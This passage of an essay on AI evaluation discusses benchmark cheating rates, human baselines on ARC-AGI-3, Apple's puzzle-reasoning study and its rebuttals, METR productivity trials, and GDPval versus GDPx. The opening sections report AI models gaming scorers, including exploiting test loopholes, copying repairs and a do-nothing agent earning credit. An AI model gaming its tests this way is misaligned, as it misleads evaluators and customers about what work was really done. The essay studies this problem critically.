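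These checks also matter for rankings, because models differ greatly in how often they cheat, and a lenient scorer will tend to favour the model that cheats more. On the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, the cheating rate was 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 75 percent for Gemini. The security company Gray Swan found rates of 4.1 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. These rates depend on the scenarios tested, so they can't be used to adjust scores on other benchmarks.

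### Whether gaming shows capability

Some people will see a system that outwits its examiner as more intelligent, and they have a point. To find a hidden weakness in a test environment, a system may have to explore unfamiliar software, work out how the scorer operates and write code to exploit it. A computer security test might be meant to measure those same abilities. Sol's cheating attempts are therefore evidence of technical skill.

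But a scorer that accepts a loophole in a 20-hour task gives the system credit for 20 hours of work, even if a skilled person could find the loophole in 30 minutes. So a horizon of 270 hours doesn't measure Sol's skill at finding loopholes either. Some loopholes also take very little skill, as IQuest-Coder's copied repairs and the do-nothing airline agent show. Evaluators who want to measure skill at finding loopholes should test for it separately, on tasks of known difficulty.

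How an evaluator should count gaming also depends on the claim. If a company claims that its system does people's work, a faked result is a failure, because the customer still doesn't have the software or the rendering. If the company claims only that the system can do the work, a faked result doesn't show whether it can, so the evaluator has to close the loophole and run the task again.

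## Comparing with humans and reading failures

A system that "beats humans" has beaten particular people who took a test under particular conditions. Those people might have scored higher with more time or better pay, and the system might have scored higher with a different prompt. Comparing their abilities therefore requires working out what limited each score.

### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying knowledge or capacity, from performance, how someone uses it on a given occasion. The distinction comes from Noam Chomsky's linguistics, and Firestone (2020) applies it to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas someone who speaks only English and can't follow a conversation in Mandarin lacks the competence.

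Psychologists who study babies and animals have long had to tell these two kinds of failure apart. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they may just have poor control of their hands. To find out, researchers showed babies puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in the air. The babies stared longer at the floating objects, which suggests that they expected things to fall.

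Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees may fail to learn English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky with people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned its grammar. This made it much more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

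Success can mislead in the same way. According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), psychologists recognize that a student can do well by cheating without being competent, or do badly from anxiety despite being competent. Researchers who study language models apply this distinction between performance and competence almost only to discount successes. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes a related bias, "anthropofabulation", in which critics compare machines with an inflated view of human ability. A critic who faults a model for getting one in twenty long multiplications wrong should first find out how often people get such problems wrong.

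### What equal conditions require

Let S be a score, A the score that ability alone would earn, and C the points lost to obstacles unrelated to that ability. Then S = A − C, and with m for the machine and h for the humans,

$$S_m - S_h = (A_m - A_h) - (C_m - C_h).$$

The gap in scores equals the gap in ability only if the obstacles lower both scores by the same number of points. Suppose the machine and the people would both score 90 on ability alone, but an awkward answer format takes 30 points off the machine's score and tiredness takes 10 off the people's. The machine then trails by 20 points even though it is equally able.

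Identical test conditions can affect people and algorithms differently. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that a session of 500 questions tires people but not an algorithm. Firestone suggests three ways to make a comparison fair, each based on an experiment in image recognition.

Researchers can give the machine a human limitation. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make a neural network label a cat as a dog, which looks like a deep difference between networks and people. Elsayed and colleagues looked for changes that would still fool networks when the picture first passed through a model of the human retina. The altered cats looked somewhat like dogs to people too, and people who saw them only briefly tended to call them dogs.

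Researchers can also test people under the same limitations as a machine. Some networks confidently label meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "bagel", but they have to pick from a fixed list and can't answer "grey bars on a swirl". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

Researchers can also adapt the task separately for people and networks. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the piece shrinks past a certain point. Networks' accuracy declined gradually on the same pieces, but researchers had selected those pieces for people. When Funke and colleagues selected pieces for the networks instead, the networks' accuracy dropped sharply too.

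Some differences remain after such adjustments. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, which people find trivial, and all nine did about as well as guessing. Blurred vision didn't explain the result, and the people and networks had the same two answers to choose from. Firestone accepts this as a deep difference, though the finding applies to the kind of network tested, not to machines in general.

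Humans and language models are often tested under unequal conditions. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), human participants may get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while the models get only the question. A model that has never been trained to follow instructions may also assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one but fail to reply in the required format, and an evaluator who reads only the reply will not see those probabilities.

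### Three human scores for the same games

ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each of its ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games without instructions. There are three ways to turn their results into a human score, and they produce very different numbers.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that at least two of the ten testers completed every level of each game. Games that fell short of this went back to their developers, so the 100 percent is a rule for choosing games and not a discovery about people. The rule could even admit a game that most people can't solve. If only one person in ten could complete a game, the chance that at least two of ten testers would do so is

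$$1 - 0.9^{10} - 10 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{9} \approx 0.26.$$

Six or more testers solved many of the games, so most are probably easier than that.

The official baseline is the median number of moves among only those testers who completed the level. Suppose five of ten testers complete a level, in 36, 38, 40, 60 and 80 moves. The baseline is then 40. If ARC Prize scored the testers as it scores AI systems, by squaring the ratio of the baseline to their own number of moves, the five finishers would get about 123, 111, 100, 44 and 25 percent. The other five would get zero, so the ten would average only about 40 percent.

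OpenAI estimated the average tester's actual score from ARC Prize's gameplay logs and arrived at 48 percent.

| Human measure | Human result | What a system needs to match it |
|---|---:|---|
| At least two of ten testers complete the game | 100% of games | Complete every game, at any pace |
| Median of those who complete a level | 100% by definition | Complete every level in about as few moves |
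| Average of all testers | about 48% | Complete just under half of the games at the baseline pace |

A system that scored 60 percent would therefore beat the average tester but still fall far short of the "human baseline". GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3 percent on the public games is 38 percent of human level by the second measure and 80 percent by the third. The paper's abstract contrasts the 100 percent with AI scores below 1 percent, but the 100 percent counts games that some people completed, while the AI scores measure how efficiently a single system played. Comparing those systems with the average tester would have been fairer, and the gap would still have been very large.

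The 48 percent figure may understate what people can do. Unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, although testers had 20 minutes before anyone asked them to finish. Many testers seem to have given up early, perhaps because they earned $5 for each game they completed and wanted to try an easier one. However, ARC Prize probably raised the human results by excluding some sessions in which testers rushed through games with little effort. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people on Chollet's original puzzles, describes its averages as showing how a paid internet worker typically does "at the given pay rate".

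The result also depends on whether the evaluator counts moves or money. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. But a person loses almost nothing by pressing an extra key, and the $5 bonus didn't depend on the number of moves, so testers had little reason to think hard before each one. The testers cost far less than Astra. They were paid about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, while Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each.

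The choice of average also affects how a system compares with people. ARC Prize tested 407 people on ARC-AGI-2, the previous puzzle set. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives a median of 2.2 minutes per successful answer, and the later *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives an average of about five minutes per task. Both figures can be right, because a few slow solvers raise an average more than a median and a task can require more than one answer. But a system that takes four minutes would be slower than people by the first figure and faster by the second.

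*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI systems' chemical and biological capabilities, lists what readers need to know about a human baseline. Evaluators should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had, along with any differences between the human test and the AI test. If they summarise the human scores differently from the AI scores, they should justify it. ARC Prize, for example, justifies using a median of finishers on the grounds that one unusually good or bad player can't distort it. Under STREAM, evaluators with no human baseline should explain why.

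### Apple's puzzle experiment

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, one of the best-known arguments that AI systems can't really reason. They tested "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of thought before answering, on puzzles whose size they could increase step by step while keeping the rules the same.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers have to swap sides. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

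The team ran each model 25 times on each puzzle at each size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models could write up to 64,000 tokens, or fragments of words. Ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models on easy puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and the accuracy of both groups fell to zero on hard ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

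Two further results seemed especially damaging. Near the point of collapse, the models began writing less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the team put the solution procedure in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out, the collapse came at about the same problem size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds".

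### The objections and the first rebuttal

Lawsen wrote the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), largely with the AI model Claude Opus. The paper's best objection is that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. Six or more pairs can't all cross in a boat that holds three, but the Apple team included such puzzles and counted every answer as a failure.

Lawsen also objected that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions don't fit within the token limit. A 15-disk tower takes 32,767 moves. At about ten tokens per move, that is roughly 328,000 tokens, five times the limit. The table shows the length of the shortest solution for towers of several sizes. The last column, added for illustration, gives the chance of a perfect solution if a model has an independent 99 percent chance of getting each move right.

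| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | under 0.01% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | under 0.01% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | under 0.01% |

The token limit rules out 13 or more disks but can't explain a collapse at eight. Lawsen's first version seemed to explain it by assuming that models had to write out the whole list of moves again at every step, which would make them run out of room at about seven disks. Commenters pointed out that models don't do this. In the corrected version, Lawsen admits that the collapse comes well before the limit, but argues that models choose to stop early, and quotes one that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

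That may explain some unfinished answers, but not illegal moves. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that on the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, the first mistake typically came around move 40. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a similar failure on a seven-disk tower, in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, made an illegal move at step 23, kept going, and wrote that the puzzle was solved at move 63, which is the length of the six-disk solution.

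Lawsen's other evidence was that several models did very well on a 15-disk tower when asked for a short program that prints the moves, though Lawsen acknowledges having run too few trials for firm conclusions. The test also measures a different skill, since the program is a textbook exercise and the same few lines work for any number of disks. Success shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could work through the moves themselves.

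According to The Decoder, Lawsen later described his paper as a joke full of errors. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, used this against people who had cited it as a refutation. He was right that it didn't refute Apple's paper, but its point about unsolvable puzzles is correct whatever Lawsen intended. The Apple team dropped those puzzles from its revised version, along with towers of more than 12 disks. The team kept its conclusion because most models had already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

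### What a replication found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each size ten times. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and gave the model the current position before each request. This removed the need for a long answer and was closer to how people play, since a person can see the disks. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together struggled from four disks onwards. They mostly avoided illegal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

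The River Crossing results were very different. When the researchers used only solvable puzzles, the model reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat that held four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that held three.

The solutions explain those results. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. Repeating this moves 100 pairs in 197 crossings without separating an actor from their agent. A boat for three forces the player to split up pairs and search for a safe order. A longer solution is therefore not always harder, although Shojaee and colleagues used the number of moves to compare puzzles. They were surprised that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing, and suggested that it had seen few River Crossing examples in training. The simpler explanation is that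 every move in the Tower of Hanoi follows a fixed rule, while River Crossing requires a search.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues go too far when they attribute the original River Crossing failures to unsolvable puzzles. The models in the Apple study also failed the version with three pairs and a two-person boat, which is solvable and was easy for Gemini. A more likely explanation is that Gemini was better at this puzzle. That also weakens the Apple team's conclusion about reasoning models in general, which they based on only a handful of models.

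The essay *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* advises ruling out mundane explanations before accepting a grand one. The most obvious mundane explanation for failures on the Tower of Hanoi is that small errors accumulate. As the table shows, a model that gets 99 percent of its moves right will usually solve five disks and almost never ten. To test this explanation, Shojaee and colleagues removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words. The collapse still occurred, slightly earlier than before, so random word choice isn't the cause.

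A constant rate of slips doesn't fit the reported numbers very well either. A first mistake at around move 40 suggests about one slip in 40 moves, and at that rate a model would solve the five-disk puzzle only 46 percent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it nearly every time. Slips therefore probably become more common as the tower grows, which would mean that these models had trouble keeping track of larger positions. That is a limitation of mid-2025 models, but a much narrower one than an inability to reason, and it doesn't show what late-2026 models can do.

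Lawrence Chan, quoted by The Decoder, raises another objection, asking why anyone should judge a language model without tools when products such as ChatGPT can run code. Shojaee and colleagues reply that a teacher who sets an integration problem already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. As with the harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, whether to allow tools depends on whether the claim is about the product or the model alone.

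### A limit of the system or a limit of the test

Under-elicitation occurs when a test fails to bring out the best performance a system is capable of. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites Harding and Sharadin's definition, by which a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". Requiring reliability excludes lucky successes, and requiring appropriate conditions excludes failures caused by the test. But a developer can always say that the conditions weren't appropriate, so evaluators need a way to check that claim.

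The best way to check whether a failure comes from the test or the model is to remove one suspected obstacle and leave the rest of the task unchanged. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled once the harness preserved the model's earlier reasoning, so the test caused much of the original failure. Asking for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time removed the need for long answers, but the failure at eight disks remained, so answer length can't fully explain it.

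An experiment that removes several obstacles at once is harder to interpret. *ARC-AGI-3* cites the success of the Duke University harness on one game as evidence that the interface format wasn't holding models back. But that harness also let the model run code to look up its past moves, so although the result shows that the model could read the grid, it doesn't rule out harm from losing its memory between moves. The later experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that such losses can do a great deal of harm.

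The evaluator also has to make sure that the help doesn't supply the ability being tested (for example, by giving hints about a game) or change the task (for example, by asking for a program instead of a list of moves).

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that a task's incidental demands can mask what a model is able to do. An evaluator can check for this by giving the model a very easy problem in the same format. If the model can't correctly write down the solution to a one-disk Tower of Hanoi, it has a problem with the format, and its failure at eight disks shows nothing about its ability to plan.

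The number of attempts sets a limit on what a failure can prove. If a model fails all n independent attempts, the highest success rate still compatible with that result, at the usual 95 percent level, is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26 percent, and 25 failures out of 25 with a rate of up to 11 percent. More attempts narrow the range, but only for the prompt and settings used. A thousand failures with a bad prompt are still mostly evidence about the prompt. One genuine success refutes the claim that a system can never do something, though it doesn't show that the system can do it reliably.

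### When sceptics were wrong

Before it launched ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected the number of moves to keep distinguishing people from machines, because even a system able to complete a game would need much more trial and error than a person. When the games came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 percent, which seemed to support this view. By September, Astra was completing most levels in fewer moves than the median successful tester. ARC Prize now says that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

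The expectation was reasonable, and ARC Prize deserves credit for admitting that it was wrong. It mistook a weakness of current systems for a lasting feature of machines. Part of that weakness came from the test software, but not all of it, since Astra scored 62.7 percent even with the Standard harness. The Apple team similarly suggested that its results might reflect "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Evidence for such a barrier would have to show that the failure persists across different models, with suitable prompts, and as systems improve. Within three months, the River Crossing results had failed the first test, persistence across different models.

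## Comparing the score with real work

External validity is the degree to which a test result predicts performance outside the test. A benchmark can measure the right ability, with correct answer keys and a fair human baseline, and still poorly predict how well a system would do a job. External validity matters most for claims that use OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is about economically valuable work.

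Suppose a company's payroll program pays some employees twice. In a benchmark, an AI system would get the code and a complete description of the fault, and another program would check the repair. In the company, the first report may be a one-line complaint from someone in accounts who has misunderstood the cause. The programmer has to ask around, follow colleagues' conventions, and avoid breaking a tax report that another team built on the same code. A wrong repair would also give people the wrong pay, whereas failing a benchmark task only lowers the system's score.

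Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, observe that test tasks are typically self-contained, need little prior knowledge of a project, and have automatic scoring that misses many important abilities. Even tasks taken from real projects lose some of their context. OpenAI points out that the bug reports and fixes used in coding benchmarks often came out of long discussions between the people involved. Other differences put the system at a disadvantage, because most benchmarks don't let it ask what a vague request means or improve its work after criticism, as an employee can.

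### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software repairs, a system gets credit if its code passes automated tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review AI-written code. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed 296 pull requests, or proposed changes, that five AI models had written for 95 tasks. All but 31 had passed the automated tests.

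The maintainers also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted, without knowing which changes came from people. They accepted only 68 percent of the human repairs, so their decisions are a noisy standard. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent. A model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34 percent of the time would get an adjusted score of 50 percent.

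On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, and the unadjusted scores were 35 points below. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58 percent of the tasks, and that maintainers would have accepted its code on about 23 percent, or 33 percent after the adjustment.

The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 human repairs. The true acceptance rate for such repairs could be anywhere from about 54 to 80 percent, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points, still large at either end.

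Some of the rejected code worked but was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Some passed the tests but broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the reported problem. Newer models did not always produce fewer of these serious faults. The maintainers accepted much more of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code than of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but they also found more cases in which the newer model's code passed the tests without correctly fixing the reported problem. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often but more often produced working code of poor quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved the quality.

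METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. However, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made acceptance easier than in a real project.

It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. Acceptance rose more slowly than benchmark scores, by 9.6 points a year with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. The newest model in the study came out in 2025, so the gap may be different for later systems.

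### Timing developers with and without AI

Becker and colleagues measured whether AI helps people finish real work sooner. They recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 tasks in large projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks took about two hours each. Once a developer had defined a task, the equivalent of a coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it. Most of them used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The effect of AI is

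$$S = \frac{E[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{E[\text{time without AI}]} - 1,$$

so a negative value means that AI saves time.

Defining the tasks beforehand avoids a weakness of earlier field studies, which counted lines of code or pull requests. AI can raise those numbers by writing longer code or splitting one change into several, without anyone getting more done.

With AI, the tasks took 19 percent longer, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of almost 40 percent. Even after the study, the developers believed AI had cut their time by 20 percent.

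An earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues found a 56 percent speed-up when developers wrote a very basic web server to pass tests they could see. Becker and colleagues consider that task unrepresentative of most software work and likely to resemble much of the models' training data. The two experiments also involved different people and tools, so the type of task may not explain the whole difference in their results.

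A slowdown seems odd when, according to METR, the best models of the time could solve 40 to 52 percent of SWE-bench Verified on their own. A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose a developer lets the AI try every task first. Instructing it and checking the result takes a share r of the time that the task would take by hand. The developer accepts a share u of the results and does the remaining tasks by hand. Compared with working without AI, the total time is

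$$\frac{T_{\text{AI}}}{T_{\text{hand}}} = r + (1-u).$$

The unadjusted acceptance rate in the maintainer study was 23 percent. If u is 23 percent and r is 30 percent, the work takes 7 percent longer with AI than without it. If u rises to 80 percent, AI cuts the time in half. In practice, developers can also repair a partly good result or skip the AI when they expect it to fail. METR says only that the maintainers' verdicts make the slowdown "slightly less surprising".

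The trial is weaker evidence about what a system can do alone. Someone who knows a project of a million lines of code well is hard to help, but the same tool might save a newcomer a lot of time. Becker and colleagues found evidence for five of the 21 possible explanations they examined for the slowdown. Many of the five were specific to this setting, so the researchers warn against applying the result to other kinds of work or to later models.

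### Why the trial became harder to repeat

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial, which covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI than without it, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new developers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's time.

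METR thinks both figures are probably too low because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Among those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

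One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Leaving out even one such task can hide most of the benefit of AI. Suppose a developer's ten other tasks take a total of 20 hours by hand and 19 with AI. A trial of those ten would show a saving of 5 percent. Including the omitted task, the total falls from 40 hours to 21, a saving of almost half.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this in the same data. The speed-up was 6 percent overall but 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers can tell in advance where AI helps, the tasks they held back would probably have shown larger speed-ups.

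METR ran into other problems. Developers who had several AI agents running at once worked on something else while they waited, so they had trouble reporting how long each task took. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people's own estimates. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants' median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. Value can rise less than speed if people use AI partly for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

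Those developers believed that their tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, but the tasks actually took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated the speed-up by a factor of about 1.5. If the people in the survey overestimated it by the same factor, their true speed-up would be about two times. But nobody knows whether people were still misjudging the effect this much in 2026. The survey and the second trial both suggest that AI was helping more than in early 2025, but neither shows how much more.

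### GDPval and GDPx

Some benchmarks try to get closer to real work by using tasks from particular professions. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) introduced OpenAI's benchmark, which covers 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Experts in each occupation wrote the tasks, and experts compare the finished work and choose the version they prefer. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 84.9 percent on the benchmark, according to Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro*.

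In November 2026, the semiconductor and AI research firm SemiAnalysis released *GDPx*, which Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) present as a replacement for GDPval. On its leaderboard at launch, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12.0 percent, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9 percent and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6 percent. A few months earlier, an older OpenAI model had scored 84.9 percent on another test of professional work.

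| | GDPval | GDPx |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | OpenAI, with professionals | SemiAnalysis, with 14 start-ups |
| Basis for choosing fields | Share of the economy | Expected value of advanced AI |
| Size | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations | 206 tasks in 11 fields |
| Information for the task | Supplied with the request | The system may have to find it |
| Grading | Experts choose the work they prefer | Pass or fail in some fields, partial credit in others |

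One GDPx finance task concerns a fund buying about 62 percent of a snack company for $880 million. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the system has to search about 2,000 files for the facts it needs, whereas a GDPval request contains every necessary detail. A junior analyst spends much of the day on that kind of search, so a system that writes an excellent memo when given the right six documents may still be of little use if it can't find them itself.

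Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* also says that self-contained tasks limit GDPval's realism. It compares GDPval with *APEX-Agents* (2026), for which investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote tasks that require several applications. These tasks have messier surroundings than GDPval's but take experts only a couple of hours. GDPval's take professionals about a day, by Epoch AI's estimate. Longer tasks are therefore not always more realistic.

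Having to search for information probably explains part of the gap between the two scores, but the tests also differ in their fields, their grading and the difficulty of their tasks. Evaluators could isolate the effect of searching by running the snack company task twice, once with all 2,000 files and once with only the relevant ones.

### What a score of 12 percent means

Several reports on GDPx say that the best system completed 12 percent of the work. According to Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT*, the score averages three attempts and weights the 11 fields equally. Some fields award partial credit, so 12 percent is an average grade, and the share of tasks the system fully completed may be different.

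Nearly every system scored zero in finance and law. Both fields use pass-or-fail grading by default, so a system that scored zero may have done a lot of useful partial work or none. A system with zeros in both fields and 12 percent overall must average 14.7 percent in the other nine fields.

Safety filters also lowered some scores by blocking tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). GPT-6 Astra moved from third place to first when those three fields were excluded, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. A blocked task is a failure if the claim is about what customers can get done, but it doesn't show whether the underlying model could have done the task.

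The scores are also low because the designers chose difficult tasks. Kan and colleagues explain how much expertise it takes to write finance or cybersecurity tasks that leading models solve less than 20 percent of the time. If designers look for tasks that systems usually fail, the scores can't be used to estimate how much of a lawyer's or banker's ordinary work those systems can do. GDPx also deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. GDPval therefore has a better range of occupations for judging a claim about "most economically valuable work", though GDPx has more realistic working conditions.

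The builders of both benchmarks have a stake in the results, though this doesn't show that any score is wrong. OpenAI's models compete on GDPval. Tamindir reports that the 14 start-ups that wrote the GDPx tasks sell training data to AI companies. A test that exposes weaknesses may help them sell more of it. An independent team could check both benchmarks by having professionals attempt a random sample of the tasks under the same conditions as the AI systems.

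Within four weeks of the launch, the best score had risen by more than seven points. On 26 November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported 19.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

### Whether rankings carry over

A buyer choosing between two systems may care less about how high each one scores than about which will do better at a particular job. In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, Roig (2025) tested 35 model configurations on routine office tasks such as searching text files, processing spreadsheets and querying databases. Rankings on standard benchmarks predicted the results poorly. Newer Llama and Qwen models sometimes did worse than the versions they replaced.

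Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which built the new test. Almost all the models tested can be downloaded by anyone, and the only closed commercial model was a small one. The result is a good reason to try a model on the actual job before buying it, but it is weak evidence about the leading systems of late 2026.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, found that scores on Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles had only a limited correlation with users' votes in Chatbot Arena and didn't reliably predict results in question answering, information extraction and coding. They conclude that tests of "intelligence" are poor predictors of practical usefulness. But a vote for the better of two chat replies doesn't measure work, and the three practical tasks are benchmarks too. The comparison shows that the tests give different results, but not which of them best predicts how well a system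 would do a job.

### Reported successes

Companies also report large projects that benchmark scores alone might not have led anyone to expect. According to Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model*, an early tester used the model to migrate 680,000 lines of code in less than a day, a job that could have taken a team of engineers several weeks. (The article credits this claim to OpenAI by mistake.)

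OpenAI says its models helped the chip maker AMD improve the circuits of an upcoming graphics processor by up to 14 percent on a combined measure of power use, speed and size. It also says the models cut a year of design work to less than five months, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* reports. Chip design is one of the fields in GDPx, on which no system scored above 20 percent overall.

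Both accounts come from companies that sell the models, and neither says how many attempts failed or how many hours engineers spent checking the results. Even if both are accurate, they don't conflict with low average scores. A benchmark counts every task, while a company picks the jobs where a model seems useful and keeps only the results that work. If engineers try a hundred circuit changes suggested by a model and ten make the circuit faster, they have a better chip, although a benchmark would score the model at 10 percent.

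These successes show that high scores can lead to useful work. They also suggest that some jobs suit current systems because people can check the results. Engineers can run the old and new versions of a program on the same inputs and compare the outputs, and they can simulate a circuit before anyone manufactures it. Similarly, when OpenAI tested its models on small processor designs, it gave zero to any design that didn't work.

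### When a score is likely to carry over

How well someone can check the work is probably the best guide to whether a benchmark score predicts performance on it. When the automatic check covers nearly everything the customer wants, as it may for a code migration, a benchmark with the same kind of check should predict the result fairly well. The maintainers wanted a working repair and readable code that fitted their project, and the test scores greatly overstated how well the code met those requirements.

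It also matters whether the request contains the necessary information. A score on complete requests should carry over to a job where someone prepares such requests, though the time spent preparing them then counts as part of the total work. The same score is poor evidence about a job in which the worker has to find out what the client needs, search old files or remember what colleagues agreed last month.

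The success rate a job requires depends on how much harm an undetected error would do. A system that is right 80 percent of the time can be very useful for suggesting circuit designs, since the bad ones will fail in simulation. The same rate would be unacceptable for sending payments that nobody reviews.

Finally, the score should come from tasks that resemble the whole job, including the dull and awkward parts that people would leave out of a demonstration. Under30CEO advises companies to try a system on five real tasks before buying it. Five tasks are enough to reveal a hopeless system, but too few to establish that a system is reliable. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, a system that succeeds at all five could still have a true success rate as low as 55 percent. Being equally confident that the rate is at least 95 percent would require about 60 successes in a row on randomly chosen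 tasks.

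## Combining scores and reading trends

Companies that claim their systems are generally intelligent usually cite a long table of scores, and research groups combine such tables into a single number. Many good scores are better evidence than one, but only to the extent that the tests require different abilities. A general system also has to handle the tasks that are hardest for it, so a good average isn't enough.

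### The Epoch Capabilities Index

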